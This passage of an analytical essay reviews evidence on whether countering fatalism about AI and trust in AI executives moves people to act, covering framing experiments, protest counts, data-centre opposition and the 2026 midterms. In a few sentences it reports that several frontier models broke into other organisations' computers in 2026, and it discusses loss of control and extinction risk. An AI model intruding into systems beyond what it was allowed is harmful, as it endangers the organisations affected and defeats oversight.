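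The University of Hamburg (2023) quoted Perino advising organisers not to exaggerate how many people they expect, since this could put off those who prefer medium-sized demonstrations. Party volunteers respond similarly. In *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, economists told canvassers for a major European party how many fellow members planned to canvass. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought planned less canvassing and did less of it. Motives varied widely, so some people probably find a crowd encouraging.

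Even when a large protest makes people more hopeful, their politics may stay the same. *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run around the time of a national election in Germany. Learning how many people had turned out for climate protests made participants think the movement was more effective, but didn't change their environmental attitudes or how they planned to vote.

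AI campaigners who say "we can stop this" therefore suggest that action could work, while those who say "millions of people are already stopping this" may suggest that it will work without their audience's help. People have the most reason to act when they think the outcome is open and their own effort is needed. Believing that victory is certain can weaken that reason as much as believing that defeat is certain.

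### Control over AI

Surveys on how much control people feel they have over AI mostly concern daily life. In June 2026, the polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for *AI* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), a report on British resistance to the technology. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports that 70 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to, yet 42 percent deliberately limited their use of it.

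These groups must overlap. Only 30 percent of the sample did not say that AI would be difficult or impossible to avoid, so at least 12 percent limited their use of AI even though they thought they could not easily avoid it.

Their most common reason for limiting use was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29 percent), followed by a preference for their existing way of working (22 percent). Someone can limit use for either reason without intending it as a protest or having an opinion about superintelligence.

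Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, cites an Ipsos poll in which 63 percent of US adults said that products using AI made them nervous and 63 percent expected to use AI tools more in future, so at least 26 percent said both. Bevan concludes that the public sees the expansion of AI as "all but inevitable", but people can expect to use a tool more often without thinking that nobody could stop it. In the Pew Research Center's April 2025 surveys, 55 percent of US adults and 57 percent of AI experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, so they presumably haven't decided that control is impossible.

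When people use AI because they have to, their use is therefore poor evidence that they have given up on politics. A commuter with no bus service has to drive, but she can still vote for a candidate who promises buses, and driving every day may make her more eager to. The student in North Carolina who felt she had to learn AI to compete for jobs was in a similar position. In the British survey, the youngest adults were more likely than millennials or baby boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use, and they thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

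The British results also suggest that the passivity that campaigners face is more likely to be acquiescence than rationalization. If people were rationalizing AI, they should have grown fonder of it as it became part of daily life, as Laurin's participants did with the smoking ban and the new president. Instead, the share who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38 to 34 percent. News about AI changed a great deal in that time, so other influences could have outweighed some rationalization, but these results would be unlikely if the public were coming to accept AI as a good thing.

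None of these results connects belief in inevitability to political action. To test for a link, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether they think anyone can stop the development of frontier AI and whether they have signed a petition, donated, protested or voted on the issue. The wording would matter, because a person who says AI is "here to stay" may only mean that her office won't stop using chatbots.

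## Does challenging these beliefs make people more willing to act?

Telling people that collective action works can make them more willing to act on climate change, and in some experiments they also took more action. Nobody seems to have shown this for AI risk. Researchers have tested messages about what AI is, what harm it could do and how politicians should respond, but they have not measured whether people become more active after they stop deferring to AI executives or stop thinking AI is inevitable.

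### Harris's argument

Harris gave perhaps the fullest version of the campaigners' argument in his 2025 TED talk. He called the race to build more powerful AI "insane" and asked why it continues if everyone thinks so. He answered that many people believe it is inevitable. Builders tell themselves that if they don't build it, someone else will. The public avoids thinking about the danger because taking it seriously would be overwhelming, so it puts little pressure on the builders. Investors who expect the race to continue have a similar reason to fund it. The race then continues, which makes it seem to have been inevitable.

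Harris had watched people reason this way about social media. He says they first doubted its harms and then, once there was clear evidence, called them the inevitable result of connecting people on the internet. He thinks companies could have avoided the damage by choosing different designs.

He asked his audience to suppose that nobody on Earth wanted the present AI race. The race would not happen then, since the laws of physics don't force it to, so it must depend on what people choose. This is a good reply to someone who thinks human choices make no difference, but not to someone who expects a few determined companies to keep racing even if billions of people want them to stop.

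Harris wants people to think of changing course as "difficult", because a difficult task still gives them a reason to look for a way. That fits the experiments on driving laws, in which even a small chance of avoiding a law made people resist it.

He also thinks private worry is not enough. He argues that if "everyone knows that everyone knows" the path is insane, the rational choice is to coordinate on finding another. Economists call this shared awareness common knowledge. A public event can create it, and so change what people do, even if the event teaches them nothing new about AI. For example, an engineer who thinks her company is reckless has little reason to speak up while she believes her colleagues disagree. If most of them sign a public letter, she learns that they agree with her and that they all know this about each other, so she can expect support if she objects.

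The argument makes at least five assumptions:

1. Belief in inevitability, and not just money or fear of rivals, keeps the race going.
2. People who understood the danger would agree that the present course is unacceptable.
3. They would find out that others agreed.
4. This would move them to act.
5. Their actions would change what companies and governments do.

The first assumption is plausible if the race is a stag hunt, because trust could then end the race, but it is much less plausible if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. To support the second assumption, Harris asked his audience how the facts made them feel and said that people in China or France would feel the same. But Barnett and his colleagues know the same facts and think people should welcome the automation of nearly all jobs.

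Harris supports the last assumption with precedents, saying that once the dangers were clear, countries banned nuclear tests, saved the ozone layer and prevented research on editing genes that children would inherit. The history is more mixed. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests, and the superpowers continued them for decades. Countries did phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but it helped that manufacturers could make substitutes. A Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, though a court later jailed him. Harris concedes that AI is a much harder problem than any of these.

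Experiments are best suited to testing the fourth assumption, which Harris put as "Clarity generates agency."

### Explaining that people make AI

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer than other AI research to testing a message against fatalism. FrameWorks, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, tried out messages on more than 8,000 Americans in surveys, interviews and focus groups. Its main concern was bias, such as the risk that police who use AI to plan patrols will send even more officers to neighbourhoods they already over-police. But it also wanted to correct the impression that AI runs without people.

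One message explained that people choose the data for an AI system, design and adjust the program, check the results and decide how to use them. A second message added that these people live in a biased society and pass on its biases. FrameWorks Institute reports in its methods supplement that agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4 and 6.2 percent lower among people who read these messages than among people who read nothing. Only one difference seems to have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. FrameWorks divided 3,379 people among 14 messages and a comparison group in that round, so only about 225 people would have read each message.

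These effects are small, and they partly measure whether people remembered what they had just read. Participants read that AI doesn't work without people and then rated statements such as "AI does not need human input". Someone could give the right answer without feeling more able to influence what AI companies do.

FrameWorks did measure something closer to that feeling. It asked participants about collective efficacy, specifically whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". The published results don't include any effect on the answers. FrameWorks published the figures that supported its recommendations, so it would probably have included a clear improvement if it had found one.

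The broader finding, that people came to see AI as something humans can control, comes from focus groups with 36 participants and interviews with 100. FrameWorks describes how the conversations changed but doesn't count how many people changed their minds. The surveys are also old. The supplement dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023, but it also indicates that focus groups held in August 2023 helped shape them, so some may have taken place later. Either way, most participants had little or no experience of AI that could carry out long tasks by itself.

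### Less fatalism and less fear

A message that makes AI seem controllable may also make it seem safe. The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for "identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and adding that it has no awareness or consciousness. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. FrameWorks reports that they were "seemingly reassured" to read that AI isn't conscious.

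FrameWorks welcomed this change because it wanted people to discuss bias and regulation instead of what it calls "unrealized dystopian concerns". For a campaign about AI risk, the same change would be a failure, because someone who stops seeing AI as an unstoppable menace and starts seeing it as a tool for sorting data loses their reason to protest along with their fatalism.

The definition suits the systems that FrameWorks mostly had in mind, such as programs that predict which patients will need care. It is misleading for the frontier models of 2026. These models learn patterns from data, but companies also train them by trial and error and give them tasks that take many steps. Someone told only that a model identifies patterns would not expect it to break into another company's computers, as several models did in 2026. FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical details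 and presents it as a starting point for people who know little about AI.

An AI system's lack of consciousness also doesn't imply that it is safe. A chess program can beat its opponent without feeling anything. In 2015, Altman argued that a superhuman system could wipe people out without any ill will, and his argument applies equally to a system that isn't aware of anything.

Part of the problem is that "humans can control AI" can mean two things. It can mean that people can decide whether to build a more powerful model, which is true because building one takes a company's staff, money and chips. It can also mean that people could control the model once they had built it, which is less certain. METR's reviewers were not confident that a leading company would even notice if the risk were higher than it thought. A campaign against fatalism would aim to convince people of the first meaning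 and leave them doubtful of the second, but FrameWorks did not test a message that separated the two.

### Which harms people want to act on

Harris wants people to see all the dangers of AI clearly, including loss of control. But extinction has done badly in tests of which dangers make people want to act.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about possible harms from AI, and the researchers compared how willing to act each harm made them. Environmental damage scored highest on their index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The scores seem to be relative, since the top one is exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act on extinction.

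The harm that people fear most may not be what makes them most willing to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported Social Change Lab's finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. But weapons did not make people more willing to act than environmental damage did, which suggests that fear alone does not lead people to act.

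More than a quarter of participants in the trial signed a real petition for AI regulation. This high proportion covers everyone in the study, so it doesn't show whether reading about extinction made people less likely to sign than reading about something else. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support such projects, Social Change Lab itself warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise people in the real world.

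Extinction also ranked last in an American study. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people over two days in October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. On average, a person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3).

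Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. According to the study's summary, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures preferences between messages, so it can't show how many of the 18, if any, inspired people to act. Each theme's score is also an average over only three messages, so it can depend heavily on the wording of one. A message about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the mental health theme's score. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often.

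The focus groups in the same study are a further reason for caution. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. People can therefore find a message the most compelling and still respond by retraining instead of campaigning. This may help explain why job losses came well behind environmental damage in the British study, although the two studies also differed in country and method.

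Trippenbach and colleagues think people rank extinction low because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI. People could also rank extinction low because they consider it unlikely or see nothing they could do about it. They have no obvious place to object to superintelligence, whereas they can object to a data centre at a council meeting.

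If hopelessness is the reason, the results support the campaigners' argument, and a message that paired extinction with a believable way to prevent it should do much better than one about extinction alone. If people don't believe in the danger, adding a plan would make little difference. Neither study tested adding one. There is some evidence that warnings about extinction can persuade people. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading such warnings increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms.

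Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit such a campaign could stall at minor measures, such as age limits for chatbots. The strategy would get people to act without changing their beliefs about executives or inevitability, so its success would not show that those beliefs had been holding them back.

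### Warnings from politicians

In the largest of these AI experiments, a warning changed what people wanted from government without making them more willing to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned most participants to read one of three statements about AI and automation, each attributed to an invented politician. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic version warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced version described the future as uncertain and mentioned both possibilities. The rest read no statement.

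The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether participants would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements. Among people who read nothing, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these figures as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
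|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement is the most relevant to campaigners. It increased demand for government action the most, but did not clearly increase willingness to sign. If seeing a danger clearly were enough to make people willing to act, some of the additional people who wanted government action should also have been willing to sign.

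In Battiston and colleagues' study, the balanced statement discouraged AI's supporters much more than its critics. It reduced willingness to sign a petition in favour of promoting AI by 3.4 points, which is nearly its whole effect. Their conclusion that politicising AI reduces people's potential to mobilise is true of petitions in general, but it could give campaigners the wrong impression.

Each statement also ended with the politician promising to put suitable policies in place. Readers may have felt less need to sign a petition after hearing that someone in authority intended to deal with the problem. This would be a form of deference to politicians rather than executives. Since all three statements included a promise, the experiment can't show whether a warning without one would have worked better.

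Asked whether models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by a fixed set of rules or by copying how the human brain works, only 24 percent of participants correctly chose prediction. But people who didn't know this did not respond to the statements in a clearly different way from those who did. The fall in willingness to sign after reading a political statement about AI came mainly from people with no definite opinion about AI's effect on jobs, who are the people a campaign would most like to win over.

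The experiment was about jobs, so people might respond differently to a warning about extinction. It also didn't test any statements that challenged the idea that AI is inevitable. The results are mainly evidence against the assumption that people automatically become more active when they become more worried.

### Stories of successful campaigns

Researchers have tested the hopeful part of Harris's message more directly on climate change. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh ran an experiment with about 6,000 people, using a fictional story in which ordinary people campaigned successfully for climate action. The story strengthened belief that the government responds to such campaigns. The increase was half a standard deviation, which is large for a single story. Internet searches about climate marches rose by 54 percent and donations by 19 percent.

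This is the best evidence for the last step in the campaigners' argument, because the researchers changed people's belief that action can work and then observed what they did. However, the increases are relative. If 10 percent of people would otherwise have searched for a march, a 54 percent increase would raise that to about 15 percent. Searching for a march is also much easier than going to one. And a moving story may affect readers in other ways, such as making them admire its heroes, so the change in belief may not explain the whole effect.

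*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy in a single experiment with 31,324 Americans. Using the same sample and outcome measures makes the comparison fairer. The outcomes included joining climate groups and committing to share information or attend demonstrations, along with political and financial support.

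In the most consistently effective approach, people read about successful campaigns and the happiness and friendships that come from taking part, then were asked to write about such experiences. They read, for example, that the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, had helped advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act. The approach increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Because it combined evidence that campaigns work with the claim that taking part feels good, the experiment can't show which part made the difference. The approach was also the best of 17 tested, so its result was probably partly luck, and a repeat would likely find a smaller effect.

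Another of the 17 approaches resembled Harris's idea of common knowledge. Participants were told that a growing share of Americans, now about 57 percent, were angry about their country's inaction on climate change. Goldwert and colleagues did not find this approach the most effective. Hearing that many others share their anger may motivate people less than hearing that people like them have won.

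The most effective message may differ between groups. The message about successful campaigns worked best among Democrats. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure and sacred also did well overall, and had positive effects even among Republicans. That appeal contained little about whether protest works, so its success fits the earlier finding that moral conviction can motivate people regardless of how likely they think success is.

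These results may not fully apply to AI. Climate campaigners have had decades to win victories, and many Americans already belong to or sympathise with their movement. Campaigners on AI risk have fewer successes to describe. They could use a fictional one, as Page, Ruebeck and Walsh did, but readers might see a story about defeating superintelligence as science fiction.

### From intention to action

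In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most participants who said they would act on AI did not. Almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

Suppose a message reaches a million people and makes an additional 10 percent of them willing to sign. If these 100,000 people follow through at the same rate as those who were already willing, about 7,000 will sign. The true number might be lower, because people who were only just persuaded are probably less committed. Still, 7,000 signatures could be worth having if the message is cheap to send.

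The size of the gap depends on how much effort signing takes. Battiston and colleagues wanted to show the petition link as soon as people agreed to sign, but the polling company required them to put it on the final screen. People then had to go to another website and sign publicly. The far higher signing rate in Social Change Lab's trial may reflect an easier procedure, a more appealing petition, or participants having just spent time reading about harms.

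Battiston and colleagues also could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, because the signatures were on another website. They know how each statement affected willingness to sign, but not how it affected actual signing. A statement could have made people more willing to sign without leading more of them to do so.

People may also be wrong about what would motivate them. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the British branch of the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test climate messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. When the researchers asked people what would motivate them, they said gentle, polite messages. But urgent messages that told people what to do and pictures of floods close to home worked better on the Facebook users, according to LSE, Shreedhar's university.

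This is a problem for any study that asks people to choose the most compelling message, including the one that ranked extinction last. Urgent warnings might work even if people say they dislike them. But the Facebook trial doesn't show that urgent warnings about AI would work, because superintelligence is not a familiar danger like a flood in one's own city.

The trial also avoided demand effects, a problem in most survey experiments. Participants who have just read a message about the importance of acting can usually guess what the researchers hope to find, and some answer accordingly. The trial reached people scrolling through Facebook, who had no researcher to please. Asking participants for money also offers some protection, because they would have to pay to please the researcher.

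Demand effects are especially likely when researchers ask people whether their thinking has changed. In a FrameWorks pilot survey of 250 people, 21 percent said that their understanding of AI had changed after they read a one-sentence definition. Some may have said so out of politeness, and others may have misremembered what they thought before. A small pilot of outreach on AI risk also relied on people's own reports of change, so it is weak evidence that the outreach persuaded anyone and weaker evidence that it led anyone to act.

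Even real changes in opinion can fade quickly. About two months after their experiment, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between those who had read different statements. They point out that major events had intervened, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, though any real campaign would also have to compete with the news.

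Whether a message's effect lasts matters less for some actions than for others. A signature or donation counts even if the person has forgotten the message by the following week. But a movement needs people who keep coming to meetings, and a single message is unlikely to produce them. In *A climate action intervention boosts key psychological drivers*, Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) followed people over time and tested an intervention aimed at several motives at once. It increased climate advocacy, sustainable eating and support for education. Campaigners on AI may also need to keep in touch with people after persuading them.

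### An untested message about executives

No published experiment seems to have tested the message that AI executives lack the knowledge people think they have. The closest tests concern executives' motives and power. In its surveys, FrameWorks tested a message that corporations control most new technology and can use AI to increase their profits while ignoring the harm, and that people can hold them accountable by acting together. FrameWorks did not include this message among the results that support its recommendations.

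Another FrameWorks message, which compared AI to an echo of society's biases, did somewhat better by mentioning power. When it also explained that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 6.5 percent compared with people who read nothing. Without that explanation, the increase was 1.75 percent. This suggests that drawing attention to who controls AI can make it seem more harmful, but FrameWorks measured opinions about bias, not willingness to act on AI risk.

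Few Americans trust AI leaders, so a message about executives' motives would also repeat what most people already believe. A message about what executives know could be more surprising. For example, someone might distrust Altman but assume that his engineers have a plan for controlling superintelligence. That person would learn something important from hearing that nobody has published a convincing one.

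That person might conclude that the public has to step in, but she might also despair or leave the problem to the government. The climate results suggest that she would be more likely to act if the message also gave her an example of people like her succeeding.

Telling people that AI executives don't know what they are talking about could also weaken some of the campaigners' own evidence. Campaigners often quote executives' warnings about extinction, and an audience persuaded by this message may dismiss those warnings along with the reassurances. Quoting Amodei's admission that people in his field do not understand how their own AI works carries less of this risk, because listeners can believe it without deciding that he is ignorant about everything.

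## What has happened as trust in AI executives has fallen?

People have taken much more action on AI since the start of 2025, mostly by opposing data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI models. Protests about AI risk have also grown, but the largest drew only about a thousand people.

If the campaigners' argument is right, people should become more active as they lose faith in AI executives. The past two years are a rough test, because there is no control group and trust has fallen only modestly. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly dropped by four percentage points between 2025 and 2026, and in 2023 most voters already did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves.

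### Protests, petitions and blocked projects

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban them. The number of groups opposing data centres more than doubled during the quarter, to 833, according to Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*.

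The surge then levelled off. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion, and 843 groups, for April to June. In the same months, a petition against one proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. Anyone can sign an online petition, so many signers may live far from the site. The project counts combine cancellations with delays, and a developer who loses in one county may build in another.

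Most of these campaigns are about electricity bills, water and land. People also worry about jobs. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades and 5 percent expected it to increase them. But this worry has produced much less visible protest than data centres have. Parents have achieved a good deal through the courts over harm to children. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, after several families sued it.

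Protests about loss of control have been much smaller than the campaigns against data centres. On 28 February 2026, people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, demanding that chief executives publicly support a pause in frontier AI development. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Protests followed in San Francisco, including one outside Anthropic's office in March (Transformer, *The AI safety movement needs normies*) and one at a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI held a larger rally in November.

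| Date in 2026 | Protest | Estimated attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others, London | 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| 17 September | "Stop the AI Race" rally, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 | Mills |

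PauseAI's largest protest roughly tripled in size in nine months, and the February march was itself far larger than the group's protest the previous summer. Petitions have also drawn more signatures. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed it, compared with about 30,000 for the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

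Action on AI risk has grown, but far fewer people have acted than say they are worried. Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that 38 percent of American adults, or about 100 million people, are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Tennessee petition alone has several times as many signatures as the superintelligence statement.

The two kinds of protest have begun to merge. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Evitable and Stop the AI Race among the partners for a national walkout on 20 October. Protesters at OpenAI's headquarters called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug held a march in London that called for urgent regulation of AI and a halt to the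 expansion of data centres. Hundreds of people marched behind giant heads of Musk and Zuckerberg. The number of people at such an event can't show how many came because of AI risk.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted directly on data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 41 local measures, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. Supporters of restrictions won all but two. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reported that most of the measures that passed were in Ohio and Illinois.

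Elsewhere, the issue mattered mainly as a campaign promise. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had campaigned on tough positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three promised moratoriums on building new data centres.

The number of votes the issue changed is harder to determine. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3 percent called them the most important issue facing the country. These results are compatible, because someone whose main concern is the cost of living may object to a data centre for raising her electricity bill. Most Republicans opposed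 having a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Some of the evidence that supporting AI hurt candidates is weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it rated as strongly favourable to AI. Whether that is surprising depends on how many House Republicans had similar records. If 80 percent did, we would expect 12 of any 15 losers to have one by chance. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue.

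*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political committees favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. This suggests that voters did not simply accept the industry's view of its own importance. But Republicans did badly in general, and Democrats won control of Congress, so any group that had backed Republicans would have done poorly.

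Distrust of the industry's motives was clearly part of the campaign. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption", because companies got tax breaks to build data centres while voters paid higher electricity bills. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Mansoor that opponents were also angry about the power of technology companies, and that voting against data centres gave them a tangible way to fight back. People could object on all these grounds without having an opinion about what AI executives know.

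Cheaper electricity might satisfy many of these voters without making frontier AI any safer. Before the election, Republicans in Congress proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop companies from passing the cost of data centres' grid upgrades on to households. It failed to pass, but a similar law might end much of the opposition.

Blocking a data centre could still slow frontier AI, whatever its opponents' motives, if the developer can't find another site. TechSpot reports that the projects disrupted in the second quarter made up more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Local victories may also persuade people that they can affect how AI develops, though nobody seems to have tested whether residents who defeat a data centre then become more willing to act on AI risk.

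### Timing and cause

Even if trust fell while action rose, the fall in trust may not have caused the rise in action. Companies were proposing more data centres, so more people had one planned nearby. Electricity prices worried voters, and an unpopular president was praising data centres. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Any of these could have made people both less trusting and more likely to act.

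Campaigns can also cause distrust. Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on adverts against data centres, according to Newsweek. Voters who saw them may have lost trust in the industry because others were already taking action against it.

The timing also fits the campaigners' argument poorly. Distrust of tech executives was widespread by 2023, yet Reason describes data centres as practically a non-issue as late as 2025. If distrust were enough to make people act, they should have acted sooner. The number of opposition groups then more than doubled in three months, but grew by only ten in the next three. No published measure of trust in the industry has moved so abruptly. New construction plans and the start of state legislative sessions in January probably explain the pattern better.

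Distrust may still have helped. A resident who believes a developer's promises about water and electricity has little reason to fight the project, so the same plan might meet less resistance in a more trusting town. On this view, people act when they distrust a company and have a nearby target to oppose, and AI risk rarely provides such a target.

### Worried voters in Britain

The campaigners' argument concerns trust in executives, but what people do about their worries may depend more on whether they trust anyone else to act. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that in a December 2025 survey of 2,774 UK adults, 69 percent were concerned about the future of AI and 19 percent were excited. Eighty-five percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80 percent distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48 percent who did not trust it at all.

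The governing Labour Party had lost a large share of its voters since the 2024 election, and those who left were more worried about AI than those who stayed. UK Compass concludes that distrust in the state's ability to act determines which party worried voters move to. Those who still believe the state can act move to the left-wing Green Party, while those who have given up on it move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party.

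The best evidence for this comes from two groups in UK Compass, which sorted the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. "Pragmatic Sceptics", 16 percent of the public, use AI heavily and distrust the government but think the system can be fixed. Among them, Labour's support fell from 40 to 16 percent, and 40 percent were switching to the Greens. "Disengaged Traditionalists", 24 percent of the public, have mostly never tried AI and have lost faith in the establishment. They were moving to Reform.

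These groups differ in education and much else, so AI may have had little to do with their choice of party. The regional figures don't support the theory well either:

| Region | No trust at all in the government on AI | Change in Reform's support since 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| London | 34% | +7 |
| Scotland | 51% | +21 |
| North East | 62% | +14 |
| East Midlands | 64% | +11 |

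UK Compass treats Scotland as an exception. But if we leave out London, which is unusual in many ways, Reform gained most where distrust was lowest. Four regions are too few to show a pattern in either direction.

The survey is better evidence against the idea that distrust makes people passive. The "Alarmed Populists", a fifth of the public, had an unfavourable view of almost every institution and public figure in the survey, yet 57 percent had signed a petition in the past year, as had 53 percent of "Pragmatic Sceptics". Roughly a quarter had contacted their member of parliament. Among "Market Optimists", the group with the warmest view of AI companies, 45 percent had taken no political action. However, the survey does not link these petitions to AI, and people who follow politics closely may be both more critical and more active.

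Chioma, a policy researcher in one of the focus groups, explained how someone can distrust the government and still make demands of it. She said that only a government can make rules, so people have to demand that it become capable of making them, "not that we give up on rules because we've given up on government." Her view resembles collective efficacy more than trust, because she did not think those in power would act well if left alone but thought the public could force them to act.

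People who lack that belief may give up when they hear bad news about AI executives. UK Compass cites an analysis of more than 70 countries by Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes, which found that exposing problems without offering a remedy makes people resigned and less politically engaged.

### Warnings as marketing

Campaigners who attack the industry still rely on warnings from inside it. In September 2026, protesters outside Downing Street cited an Anthropic researcher who had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). The website for the October walkout said it was time for "the people to determine the future of AI, not big tech CEOs", and it too quoted a warning that AI could kill everyone.

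Some critics think such warnings mainly serve the industry. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In 1953 tobacco executives agreed to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, to a hypothetical catastrophe. This makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

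Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them stopped. Before then, he writes, official documents on AI did not list the collapse of society among its risks. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning that AI executives had signed in May. She praised American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and some months later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

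Talk of extinction became common among politicians just as companies faced regulation, but this doesn't show that executives planned it. Kayser-Bril himself thinks they more likely noticed that the story was useful than agreed on it in secret. Politicians had another reason to take the danger more seriously in 2023, since ChatGPT had just shown them how capable AI had become.

David Krueger, the AI researcher who testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee, called the idea that concerns about AI risk are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false". He said in the testimony on openparliament.ca that these concerns go back decades, to long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He is right about the history, since the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell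 them how to keep it under control. However, companies can still use these concerns to sell products, and Krueger accepted that executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger for publicity.

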